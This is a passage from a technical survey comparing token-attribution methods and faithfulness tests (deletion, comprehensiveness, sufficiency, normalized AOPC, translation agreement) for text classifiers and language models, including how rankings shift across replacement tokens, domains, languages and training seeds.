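|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | .551 | .237 | .257 | .289 |
| Llama 3 8B | .160 | .262 | .429 | .285 |
| Qwen 3 4B | .382 | .191 | .310 | .238 |
| Qwen 3 8B | .582 | .230 | .204 | .195 |

IG has better coverage on three of the four models, but occlusion does better on the deletion test on three. On both Qwen models, the method that does better on one test does worse on the other. On two more datasets, one of fact retrieval and one of multi-step questions, occlusion does better on the deletion test in seven of eight comparisons. Each test used 500 examples, except that IG's coverage was measured on 250.

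Both tests favor certain methods. As in earlier comparisons, the deletion test favors occlusion because both use the same replacement. Coverage rewards even scores, so if a model needs one sentence of a problem much more than the others, a method that correctly gives that sentence most of the credit would be marked down.

IG's results also vary greatly between models in the same family. Its coverage falls from .551 on the smaller Llama to .160 on the larger one, with the same baseline and number of steps.

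### Whether an order survives among the gradient methods

The gradient norm beats gradient-times-input by a wide margin on BERT and RoBERTa, but generally not on the larger generative models. With fixed attention, gradient-times-input matches or beats the norm on every dataset and both measures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. On Mistral, the norm is ahead in seven of ten comparisons. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which Huang and Chan tested without fixing the attention, the norm leads in nine of ten. Most of these gaps are below .02, so small changes to the experiment could reverse them. The exception is fine-tuned Gemma, where the norm leads clearly on film reviews.

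Differences in architecture could explain part of this change. BERT's first normalization removes nearly all of the gradient-times-input score. Llama, Mistral and Gemma also normalize, but they pass an unnormalized copy of each vector to later layers. Enlarging an embedding therefore still has some effect, which gradient-times-input can detect. No study has tested this explanation directly.

Whether IG or the gradient norm does better depends more on the task. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, IG is ahead on both film-review datasets and behind on the other three, on both measures. For example, IG's sufficiency is .684 against the norm's .630 on SST2, and .572 against .642 on the "why" questions. Madsen and colleagues found a similar split on RoBERTa with Recursive ROAR, where IG was best on film reviews and worst on the artificial question-answering stories. The pattern partly holds on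 the smaller Llama with fixed attention, but on Mistral the norm is ahead in nine of ten comparisons.

IG may do better on these models with other settings. The experiments on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen used between 5 and 20 steps, and none of them varied the baseline, although the choice of baseline made a large difference on BERT. With 16 steps, IG took about ten times as long as a plain gradient, and it came last or nearly last among the gradient methods in most of Huang and Chan's averages. There is little reason to use IG at such settings on a model of this kind without first checking that it helps on the particular model and task.

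## How the choice of test changes the ranking

Some researchers keep the attribution methods fixed and compare the faithfulness tests. In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) trained a CNN on film reviews and explained its prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked four explanations by sufficiency, and again by the share of words they had to remove, starting with the highest-scoring, before the predicted label changed. They call this second measure, which Nguyen had also used, a decision-flip metric.

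| Method | Rank by sufficiency | Rank by decision flip |
|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| IG | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| LIME | 4 | 1 |

Word omission ranks best and LIME worst on sufficiency, but these positions are reversed on decision flips. This can happen because sufficiency keeps the top words and the decision-flip measure deletes them. In the earlier saturated example, the better order also depended on whether the top words were kept or deleted.

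Short sentences make the conflict more likely. This one has nine words, so 1%, 5% and 10% of it are each less than one word, and the sufficiency score depends on very few distinct cut-offs. A single sentence can't show how often such reversals happen.

### Diagnosticity

To decide which measures to trust, Chan and colleagues defined the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ as the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

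$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores $u$ as more faithful. Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, they paired real explanations with random ones:

1. Pick a random test text and a random method from LIME, word omission, the gradient (mean or L2 norm) and IG (mean or L2 norm).
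2. Compute the real explanation, and give every token a random score between 0 and 1 as the rival explanation.
3. Record whether the measure prefers the real one.

They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model (BERT or a CNN) and dataset (SST, IMDB or AG News). The table gives averages over the datasets and the number of forward passes each measure needs per text.

| Measure | BERT | CNN | Forward passes |
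|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity: correlation of scores with the probability as tokens return, lowest score first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of scores with the effect of removing each token | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip: share of tokens removed | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Decision flip: whether removing the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

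The very low figures in the last row come mostly from ties. Removing one token rarely changes the label, so the real and random explanations usually get the same score, which counts as a failure. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did best on average and need few forward passes.

Even these two measures rate random numbers as at least as faithful as a real explanation in about a quarter of the pairs, so they are more useful for averages over many texts than for judging a single explanation. Diagnosticity also doesn't measure how well they tell two real methods apart, which is harder than telling a real method from random numbers.

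The calculation assumes that the real explanation in each pair is nearly always the more faithful one. Chan and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most $\varepsilon$ if this assumption fails in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs. If it failed in a tenth of the pairs, the error could reach 10 points, far more than the gap between comprehensiveness and monotonicity. That could well happen with BERT, where Bastings and colleagues found that the mean of the gradient often missed the planted tokens.

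### Why unfamiliar inputs are a problem

A measure can also separate real explanations from random ones and still depend on how the model reacts to damaged text. Hooker and colleagues objected that a deletion test can't distinguish the loss of information from the effect of unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection is too weak. They argue that when experimenters replace tokens and a particular trained model's output changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would be a different model.

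Their own objection is that people expect importance scores to reflect what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, the model's output depends largely on incidental details of training, such as the random starting weights and the settings the developer chose.

One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance can be measured by replacing it with a mask token and calculating how much the model's output changes. The mask token never appeared alone in the training data, so the data gives no basis for preferring one output for it over another. Suppose the model gives "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative. If it gives the mask token 0.90, the importance of "awful" is 0.05. If a second model, trained from different random weights, also gives "awful" 0.95 but gives the mask token 0.20, the importance is 0.75.

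Hase and colleagues propose training the model on incomplete texts as well. Every training batch contains a second copy of each text in which only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar's masked fine-tuning uses the same idea. The extra training lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this requirement into its definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution is faithful only relative to a set of interventions, such as masking. Its scores must predict the effects of those interventions within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. A deletion test on an ordinary classifier therefore can't establish faithfulness. The paper also argues that gradients fail the first condition, because sensitivity to tiny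 changes doesn't predict the effect of large ones.

### Ways of removing a token

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing tokens from the input of BERT and RoBERTa classifiers. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured the drop in accuracy, assuming that a smaller drop means the input is more familiar to the model.

The best ways to remove a token were to replace it with the mask token or to set its attention mask to zero so that other tokens can't attend to it. Replacing tokens with zero vectors was up to 10.5 points worse than using mask tokens for BERT on SST-2, and deleting tokens was up to 4.7 points worse than using the attention mask for RoBERTa on the same dataset.

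Averaging the prediction over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best option. However, the comparison was uneven, according to the paper's supplement. For the other four options, the researchers took a majority vote over ten random deletions of each text, which tends to raise accuracy, but for plausible replacements they used only one deletion because of the computation required.

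Training models on text with some tokens removed raised their accuracy on such text by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between removal methods. Without that training, the best removal method depends on the model. Mask tokens suited BERT, but not the instruction-tuned Gemma that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested.

### Gradient methods before and after mask training

Hase and colleagues then scored explanations for ten ordinary and ten mask-trained BERT models per dataset, using 500 test texts. Their gradient score for each token is the signed sum of the gradient across embedding dimensions, which ranks tokens in the same order as the mean. IG uses mask tokens as its baseline. The table gives comprehensiveness in percentage points, where higher is better.

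| Dataset | Ordinary BERT: gradient (signed sum) | IG | LIME | Mask-trained BERT: gradient (signed sum) | IG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 7.1 | 34.0 | 82.2 | 5.8 | 43.2 | 75.3 |
| BoolQ | 2.4 | 16.8 | 52.0 | 2.3 | 12.2 | 36.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 2.9 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 1.6 | 20.9 | 34.0 |
| FEVER | 1.5 | 17.8 | 33.9 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| MultiRC | 3.8 | 15.5 | 39.8 | 1.7 | 11.8 | 28.6 |

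Mask training changed the scores a great deal but didn't change the ranking of the methods. LIME beat IG, and IG beat the signed gradient, on all five datasets and both measures, for both kinds of model. The gap between LIME and IG shrank by at least 30% on every dataset and both measures. On SNLI, for example, the gap in sufficiency fell from 24 points to 6. Part of LIME's lead on ordinary models may therefore come from how those models respond to unfamiliar text.

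Comprehensiveness scores mostly fell after models were trained on masked inputs. Hase and colleagues suggest that inputs unlike a model's training data more easily push its confidence to 0 or 1. They warn against preferring models trained without masking for their higher explanation scores.

The settings favor LIME. Both LIME and the test hide tokens through the attention mask, whereas IG uses mask tokens as its baseline. IG also explained the probability, and Bastings and colleagues found that IG with a mask baseline did much worse when explaining probabilities than logits. Too few steps can't explain IG's result, since it used 498. The gradient ranked last, but that isn't evidence against the gradient norm, which Hase and colleagues didn't test.

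They also included methods that search for the set of tokens that scores best on the test itself. The best of up to 1,000 random sets had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A more refined search reached a comprehensiveness of 88 on ordinary SNLI models, compared with 34 for IG. These results show that test scores can go much higher, but not that the winning tokens are the ones the model used.

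An example from De Cao and colleagues, discussed in the supplement, shows how sufficiency can differ from faithfulness. A model counts the 8s and 1s in a sequence and reports which digit is more common. A single 8 is enough to preserve the answer "more 8s", so it gets a perfect sufficiency score even though the model counted every 8 and every 1. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault is in the measure, not the search, which supports the case against treating sufficiency as a full definition of faithfulness.

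### How far a random comparison helps

Researchers who want to test an ordinary classifier can compare each method with random deletion. Random deletion also damages the text, so if a method lowers the output no more than random deletion does, its high score comes from the damage. Recursive ROAR's score includes this comparison, and ERASER reports random scores beside the others.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows why comprehensiveness scores need a random baseline. An experiment on written reasoning steps compared raw comprehensiveness with the share of random selections that a given selection beat. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama on SST, comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but the selection beat only 20% of the random ones because removing almost anything changed the answer.

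Comparing a method with random deletion corrects only for the average damage that random deletion does, but the method's deletions can leave text that is unfamiliar to the model in a different way. Removing "dull" and "tedious" from "the film is dull and tedious" leaves no opinion words, while removing two random words usually leaves at least one. If a model happens to classify text without opinion words as positive, the method gets credit for that accident and random deletion usually doesn't.

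Beating random deletion also doesn't show that the scores reflect anything the model learned. *Faithful to Whom?* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) cites earlier work by Zafar and colleagues in which explanations of untrained models scored well above random masking. An attribution can correctly describe what an untrained network computes, but the network's response to text comes entirely from random weights, the influence that worries Hase and colleagues.

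### Scores that shift between models

Crothers and colleagues tested whether a masking score can show that one model is easier to explain than another. They used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from a public benchmark and explained their predictions with IG, using a zero baseline and 30 steps. They then replaced tokens with unknown-word tokens, in order of their attribution scores, until the prediction changed. Fidelity is 1 minus the average share of tokens replaced, so a higher score means the prediction changed after a smaller share of tokens was replaced. If a text's prediction never changed, all of its tokens were counted as replaced.

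| Dataset | F1: BERT | RoBERTa | Fidelity: BERT | RoBERTa | Prediction never changed: BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | .910 | .920 | .491 | .455 | 35% | 36% |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | .903 | .907 | .304 | .118 | 9% | 86% |
| Civil Comments | .836 | .830 | .103 | .050 | 88% | 94% |
| Climate-change tweets | .650 | .746 | .678 | .722 | 6% | 14% |

On the Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers are equally accurate, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment shouldn't make it toxic, so RoBERTa's low score reflects sensible behavior on heavily masked text.

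If we count only the texts where masking changed the prediction, RoBERTa scores higher than BERT instead. The other texts contribute nothing to fidelity, so we can divide each published score by the share of texts whose prediction changed. This gives .33 for BERT and .84 for RoBERTa, so masking had to cover about 67% of the tokens on BERT and only 16% on RoBERTa to change the prediction. The two groups contain different texts, so these figures don't show that RoBERTa is easier to explain either.

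A correct ranking can also get the worst possible score if masking never changes the prediction. For "The beautiful images and solemn words", IG ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Masking all three lowered the probability of a positive review from 99% to 72%, but masking more words raised it back to 95%. The prediction stayed positive throughout.

Further training a model can change fidelity more than switching attribution methods is likely to. After Crothers and colleagues trained RoBERTa on texts altered to fool classifiers, its fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments rose from .05 to between .60 and .87, depending on the kind of alteration. On other datasets, fidelity sometimes fell. Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use masking scores to compare explanations of the same model, but not to compare the interpretability of different models.

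### Normalizing deletion curves

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, trace part of this problem to the range of scores that a model allows. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average fall in the output as tokens go one at a time. They demonstrate the problem with two linear models whose four inputs are all 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

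The true contributions are known here, so we can delete the inputs in the right order. For $f_1$, the total drop in output after each deletion is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For $f_2$, it is 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ gets the higher score because it relies on fewer inputs.

Interactions between inputs also change the limits of the score. In Edin and colleagues' examples, the best possible average is 0.6 when either of two inputs is enough to produce an effect and 0.925 when the effect needs both. Among real classifiers tested on the same dataset, the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second.

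Their correction rescales each score between the worst and best that any deletion order achieves on that model and text:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}.$$

Both perfect explanations above then score 1. Finding the exact limits means checking every order, so Edin and colleagues did this only for texts of up to 12 words and used a beam search for longer ones. They found eleven published studies that compare uncorrected scores between models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. The conclusion that mask-trained models score worse depends on such a comparison, but the ranking of LIME, IG and the gradient within each kind of BERT does not.

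Normalizing can change how methods rank on average across texts, but not on a single text, where all methods share the same limits. Suppose AOPC can range from 0 to 0.8 on one text and from 0 to 0.1 on another. Method A scores 0.4 and 0.1, and method B scores 0.6 and 0.02. B has the higher plain average, 0.31 to 0.25, but after normalization A averages 0.75 and B about 0.48. The order changes because the plain average gives more weight to texts with a wider AOPC range, while the normalized average weights all texts equally.

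### Replacements and chance in language models

Basu and Chakraborty combined two ways of changing the text with a test against chance. They applied this method to attention and gradient scores on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The test keeps the top 20% of tokens and either deletes the rest or replaces them by retrieval infill. Retrieval infill draws tokens from other texts in the dataset, excluding words on a list of label clues.

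The score is the share of the original evidence that survives:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{s(\text{altered text}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for its prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. Deleting everything except "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so 79% of the evidence survives. Filling the gaps with random words gives 0.61, or 39%.

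They repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so 50% is chance. In the example, the same two words beat 92% of the random sets with deletion and 68% with infill. The table shows how many of the seven models have an average win rate above 50%. It also shows the average and largest differences between the two operators for attention, in percentage points.

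| Dataset | Attention, deletion | Attention, infill | Gradient, deletion | Average difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.1 | 8.8 |
| IMDB | 6 | 5 | 5 | 8.8 | 22.8 |
| e-SNLI | 7 | 6 | 5 | 9.4 | 43.8 |
| AG News | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| All | 24 of 28 | 21 of 28 | 14 of 28 | 6.5 | 43.8 |

In the deletion test, the gradient beats chance in only half of the cases, and attention has a higher win rate than the gradient in 25 of 28 cases. In several SST-2 examples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the gradient selected a word such as "a" instead of an adjective.

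Changing the operator can reverse the ranking. On e-SNLI with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, attention narrowly beats the gradient with deletion, at 86.4% against 83.7%. With infill, attention falls to 42.6%, below chance, while the gradient stays at 83.4%. Both tests used the random comparison, so it didn't remove the effect of the operator.

The largest difference between deletion and infill is a Llama result on e-SNLI, where texts are short, but short texts don't show larger differences in general. Without that result, the e-SNLI average drops to 3.7 points, well below the 8.8 on long IMDB reviews. Length seems to have more effect on which operator gives attention the higher win rate. That operator is deletion for six of seven models on SST-2's short sentences and infill for four of seven on IMDB. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, whereas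 infill preserves its length.

Masking had an even stronger effect. On 100 SST-2 sentences with GPT-2, attention won 59.8% of the time with deletion and the gradient 52.8%. Replacing words with unknown-word tokens instead lowered these rates to 12.9% and 22.0%, reversing the order. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs and don't use masking on models like GPT-2.

They also tested BERT, where the order depends on the dataset. On SST-2, LIME retained the most evidence (.617), followed by IG (.492) and the gradient (.394). On IMDB, the gradient led (.519), with LIME (.182) and IG (.149) far behind. The paper reports that no IG explanation on either dataset was significantly better than chance, but its test can't detect small numbers of successes. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 texts at once, at least 50 explanations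 must reach that value before any counts as significant, so the reported rate can be zero even when dozens of explanations are good.

### What a ranking needs to report

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Their survey covers choices such as what counts as a missing feature and which reference input and altered inputs a method uses. The experiments suggest that readers need five details about rankings of methods on text.

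Readers need to know which replacement token the test used, and which one each method used if it removes tokens or relies on a baseline. Otherwise they can't tell whether occlusion or LIME had an advantage because its replacement matched the test's. The same problem exists outside text. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the value that replaced the deleted parts of the input.

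They also need the class that the scores explain and whether the output was a logit or a probability. Stating the class would settle whether Atanasova and colleagues' poor results for signed methods come from a mix-up.

The aggregation rule matters as much as the method's name. Hase and colleagues compute "gradient" scores with a signed sum, while Chan and colleagues use either a mean or an L2 norm.

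The random comparison should use the same model, replacement and number of tokens as the test. The number of tokens also matters for soft deletion scores, as Huang and Chan showed in their correction. Even when all of these match, the cut-off can change which method wins. On German texts with GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty found that the gradient beat attention when they kept the top 10% of tokens (54.5% against 47.2%), but did much worse when they kept half (42.0% against 66.6%).

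A ranking needs a measure of uncertainty that covers both the choice of texts and the training of the model. Hase and colleagues resampled the test texts and their ten trained models together, which gave IG a comprehensiveness of 17.8 ± 2.5 points on FEVER. For language models that classify through a prompt, the prompt's wording adds uncertainty. Across five prompts for GPT-2 on SST-2, attention's win rate ranged from 10.7 points above the gradient's to 11.8 points below it. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 52% of the sentences correctly, so the explanations were for a model that could barely do the task.

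## Whether rankings carry over to other domains, languages and training runs

An attribution method that does well on English film reviews may not do well on other texts, in other languages or after retraining. Four studies test this directly, each changing the texts or the model while keeping its own methods and tests fixed. All four include gradient-times-input and IG, but only one includes the gradient norm and occlusion.

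### Text from another domain

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one kind of review and explained its predictions on others. They used two groups of three datasets. The first contains SST, IMDB and Yelp restaurant reviews, and the second contains Amazon reviews of digital music, musical instruments and pantry goods. They tested each model on its own dataset and on the other two in its group, using five random seeds.

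They compared gradient-times-input and zero-baseline IG with DeepLIFT, attention weights and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. Let $p(0)$ be the probability of the predicted class when every embedding is zero. Their versions of the usual measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{p(x) - p(x \setminus r)}{p(x) - p(0)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = 1 - \frac{p(x) - p(r)}{p(x) - p(0)},$$

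where negative differences count as zero. Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER. The table averages the published scores over the 6 tests on a model's own domain and the 12 on another domain.

| Method | Sufficiency: own domain | Other domain | Comprehensiveness: own domain | Other domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | .312 | .296 | .222 | .253 |
| IG | .308 | .293 | .228 | .262 |
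| DeepLIFT | .297 | .284 | .200 | .229 |
| Attention | .345 | .331 | .230 | .277 |
| Scaled attention | .457 | .455 | .388 | .445 |
| Random | .280 | .273 | .177 | .218 |

Comprehensiveness is higher out of domain for every method, although the models are less accurate there. But it rises more for random scores than for gradient-times-input or IG, so the lead of these two methods over random shrinks slightly.

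On SST sentences, IG has a comprehensiveness of .26 with the model trained on SST, compared with .19 for random scores. With the model trained on IMDB, the scores are .33 and .27, so IG's score is higher but its advantage over random falls from .07 to .06. Both scores may rise because the model is less stable on unfamiliar text, so that removing almost any words changes its output more.

A smaller denominator can also raise the score. Suppose removing the top words lowers the probability by 0.2. If zeroing the whole text lowers it by 0.8, comprehensiveness is 0.25. If zeroing lowers it by 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.5. Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading and recommend judging each method by its distance from random.

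Scaled attention ranks first on both measures in all 18 tests, so its lead carries over to other domains. The study provides much less evidence about the gradient methods. Gradient-times-input and IG are never more than .02 apart, and in a few out-of-domain tests gradient-times-input only matches the random baseline.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also explained the predictions of two models, trained on different domains, on the same texts and compared the top 10% of tokens. The two models shared 54% to 67% of these tokens under gradient-times-input and 56% to 69% under IG, but only 16% to 46% under scaled attention. The most stable methods were therefore not the best in the deletion test. All the models started from the same pretrained BERT, so the stable token rankings may partly reflect properties of BERT that fine-tuning hardly changes, such as the sizes of its embeddings.

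### Text from a later period

Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, kept the task the same and varied the date of the test texts. They trained BERT on the older part of each of six datasets (AG News, two sets of fact-checked claims or stories, two kinds of Amazon reviews, and Yelp), then tested it on texts from the same period and from two later periods. For AG News, the training texts date from 2004 to 2006 and the later test texts from 2007 and early 2008.

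Each score is a multiple of the random score. On AG News, the methods ranked in the same order by comprehensiveness in all three periods. Scaled attention scored about 3 times as high as random, plain attention 2.2 to 2.5 times, and gradient-times-input and IG about 2 times. The faithfulness scores did not fall even though the model's F1 dropped from 89.1 to 85.5.

The result was very different on FactCheck, a set of stories that the model classifies as truthful or as misinformation. Gradient-times-input and IG both had about 1.95 times the comprehensiveness of random on stories from the training period, but 0.91 to 1.10 times on later ones. Scaled attention fell from 2.85 to about 1. The model's F1 stayed between 70 and 74, so a developer monitoring only accuracy would have missed the change.

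This study therefore supports carrying over a ranking on AG News but not on FactCheck, where even the gap from random disappeared. On the digital music reviews, comprehensiveness and sufficiency disagreed in every period. Gradient-times-input and IG scored 1.7 to 2.3 times the random baseline on comprehensiveness, but only 0.7 to 0.8 times the baseline on sufficiency.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a second BERT on only the 20% of tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and checked how often it reproduced the first model's predictions. On later Yelp reviews, it did so about 80% of the time with DeepLIFT's tokens and 55% with gradient-times-input's, although gradient-times-input had the higher sufficiency. They conclude that sufficiency can't be trusted, but the conflict doesn't show which measure is wrong, because the second BERT may use tokens the first one ignored, the same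 problem as with Denil and colleagues' extracts.

### Comparing a text with its translation

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, used translations to avoid testing on half-deleted text. They fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R, multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, on MNLI's English sentence pairs, using three seeds for each model. They scored the words in each English pair and in its translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French.

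A faithful method should give similar scores to a text and its translation if the model processes both in the same way. An alignment program matched the words. For example, "8pm" corresponds to "20 Uhr" in German, so the scores of "20" and "Uhr" were added before being compared with the score of "8pm". The measure is the average rank correlation between the English scores and the matched scores.

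They varied the attribution method, the aggregation rule and the output separately. The output was either the predicted class's score or the loss, which measures the model's error against the correct label. These are the results for the predicted class's score, with variation between seeds after the ± sign. The comprehensiveness results cover only the English texts.

| Method | Agreement between translations: mBERT | XLM-R | Comprehensiveness: mBERT | XLM-R |
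|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | .628 ± .003 | .505 ± .001 | .313 ± .018 | .319 ± .009 |
| Gradient-times-input, L2 norm | .707 ± .001 | .734 ± .003 | .314 ± .011 | .316 ± .021 |
| Gradient-times-input, mean | .056 ± .002 | .062 ± .001 | .266 ± .016 | .323 ± .011 |
| IG, L2 norm | .591 ± .009 | .628 ± .018 | .299 ± .004 | .321 ± .028 |
| IG, mean | .186 ± .008 | .190 ± .021 | .256 ± .033 | .353 ± .021 |
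| Occlusion | .228 ± .007 | .068 ± .028 | .273 ± .034 | .307 ± .029 |
| Embedding, L2 norm | .699 ± .000 | .694 ± .000 | .294 ± .010 | .328 ± .017 |

Aggregation had the largest effect. Taking the L2 norm instead of the mean raised agreement for gradient-times-input from about .06 to more than .7. Agreement rose less when Zaman and Belinkov explained the loss instead of the predicted class, from .19 to .24 for IG with the mean and from .15 to .20 for occlusion, averaged over the two models. One likely reason for the rise is that a model can predict different labels for a text and its translation, so signed scores for the predicted class may refer to different labels. The loss refers to the correct label in both languages.

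The last row, the norm of the embedding, casts doubt on the measure. This norm doesn't depend on the model's prediction, so it can't explain one, yet its agreement is almost as high as the best method's. Words with large embeddings in one language evidently tend to have translations with large embeddings. The norm of gradient-times-input includes the embedding's size, so this tendency may account for much of its agreement too. As Ding and Koehn warned, consistency alone can't establish faithfulness.

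On XLM-R, the norm of the embedding scores higher on comprehensiveness than every method in the table except IG with the mean. Zaman and Belinkov blame unfamiliar inputs for the small differences between methods on this measure.

LIME's agreement was only .04, but they used 50 masked copies per text, which is probably too few, given Bastings and colleagues' results.

Averaged over all methods, agreement was .36 to .41 for the four main languages, but .27 for Swahili, .25 for Urdu and .14 for Thai, where the models were also less accurate. The level of agreement therefore depends on the language, but these averages can't show whether the order of the methods does too. The study does not support carrying over a faithfulness ranking or a gap from random.

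### Multilingual and monolingual models

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, tested both kinds of model on 15 tasks in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. They compared mBERT with a BERT trained on each language alone, and XLM-R with a RoBERTa for each language. They used the same five attribution methods as Chrysostomou and Aletras, and also divided each score by the random score.

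Attributions generally scored higher on mBERT than on the monolingual BERTs, but lower on XLM-R than on the monolingual RoBERTas. In French, for instance, average comprehensiveness was 1.26 on mBERT and 1.06 on French BERT, but 1.06 on XLM-R and 1.51 on French RoBERTa. IG's scores differed most between multilingual and monolingual models.

Zhao and Aletras suggest that explanations become less faithful as models grow. Replacing XLM-R with a version about twice its size widened the gap in sufficiency from −0.100 to −0.186, though the gap in comprehensiveness hardly changed. Size can't be the whole explanation, because mBERT is also larger than the monolingual BERTs but scored higher.

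Their other explanation is tokenization. A multilingual vocabulary has to cover many languages, so it splits more words into pieces. Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" ("unpleasant") whole, while mBERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". A test that removes a fixed share of tokens might remove only one of these pieces, leaving the model enough to recognise the word. The attribution method's score could then fall even though it had found the right word.

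The reported correlation between the extra splitting by the multilingual tokenizer and the difference in comprehensiveness is −0.91, based on only six pairs of models. It also seems to mix the effects of tokenization and model size, because the English sufficiency difference listed for these pairs, −0.300, is the one reported for the larger XLM-R.

Zhao and Aletras provide better evidence by swapping tokenizers. They gave the French tokenizer to XLM-R and to an English RoBERTa, with new embeddings for the French tokens, and repeated the French tests.

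| Model | Sufficiency: gradient-times-input | IG | Comprehensiveness: gradient-times-input | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | 1.198 | 1.232 | 1.267 | 1.667 |
| English RoBERTa, French tokenizer | 1.193 | 1.225 | 1.321 | 1.474 |
| XLM-R, French tokenizer | 1.242 | 1.246 | 1.266 | 1.435 |
| XLM-R, original tokenizer | 1.065 | 1.015 | 1.035 | 1.069 |

With the French tokenizer, XLM-R's scores are much closer to those of French RoBERTa than to its own earlier scores. This suggests that the tokenizer and embeddings together matter more than the rest of the network. Because the swap changes both, it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting words differently.

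On comprehensiveness, IG leads gradient-times-input on all four models, by 0.03 to 0.40. On sufficiency, gradient-times-input leads on the original XLM-R. The results support the claim that an advantage over random carries over, but its size depends heavily on the model.

Soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness did not differ significantly between multilingual and monolingual models. Zhao and Aletras take this to mean that the overall distribution of scores is equally faithful for both. But Huang and Chan showed that these measures also depend on how many words a method keeps, so the measures may have failed to detect a real difference.

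### Repeated training runs

In Zaman and Belinkov's results for agreement between translations, the variation between random seeds (the ± figures, presumably standard deviations) is less than .03, while the methods in the table differ by more than .6. Another seed would therefore be unlikely to change the main order.

The gaps in comprehensiveness are much smaller. On XLM-R, the L2-norm versions of the gradient, gradient-times-input and IG differ by at most .006, while scores vary between seeds by .009 to .028. On mBERT, gradient-times-input scores .048 better with the norm than with the mean, about three times the variation between seeds. On XLM-R, it scores slightly worse with the norm, but the difference is smaller than the variation between seeds. The standard deviations are themselves rough, since each model has only three seeds.

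Average scores can also be stable while the highlights on a particular text change. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The attribution rankings differed even when two models made the same predictions.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) compared the top 25% of tokens ranked by scaled attention across four starting points. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For the baseline models, this ranged from .33 to .44. If two sets of the same size share a fraction $s$ of their tokens, their similarity is $s/(2-s)$, so 50% to 61% of the tokens were the same. Two random sets would share about 25%.

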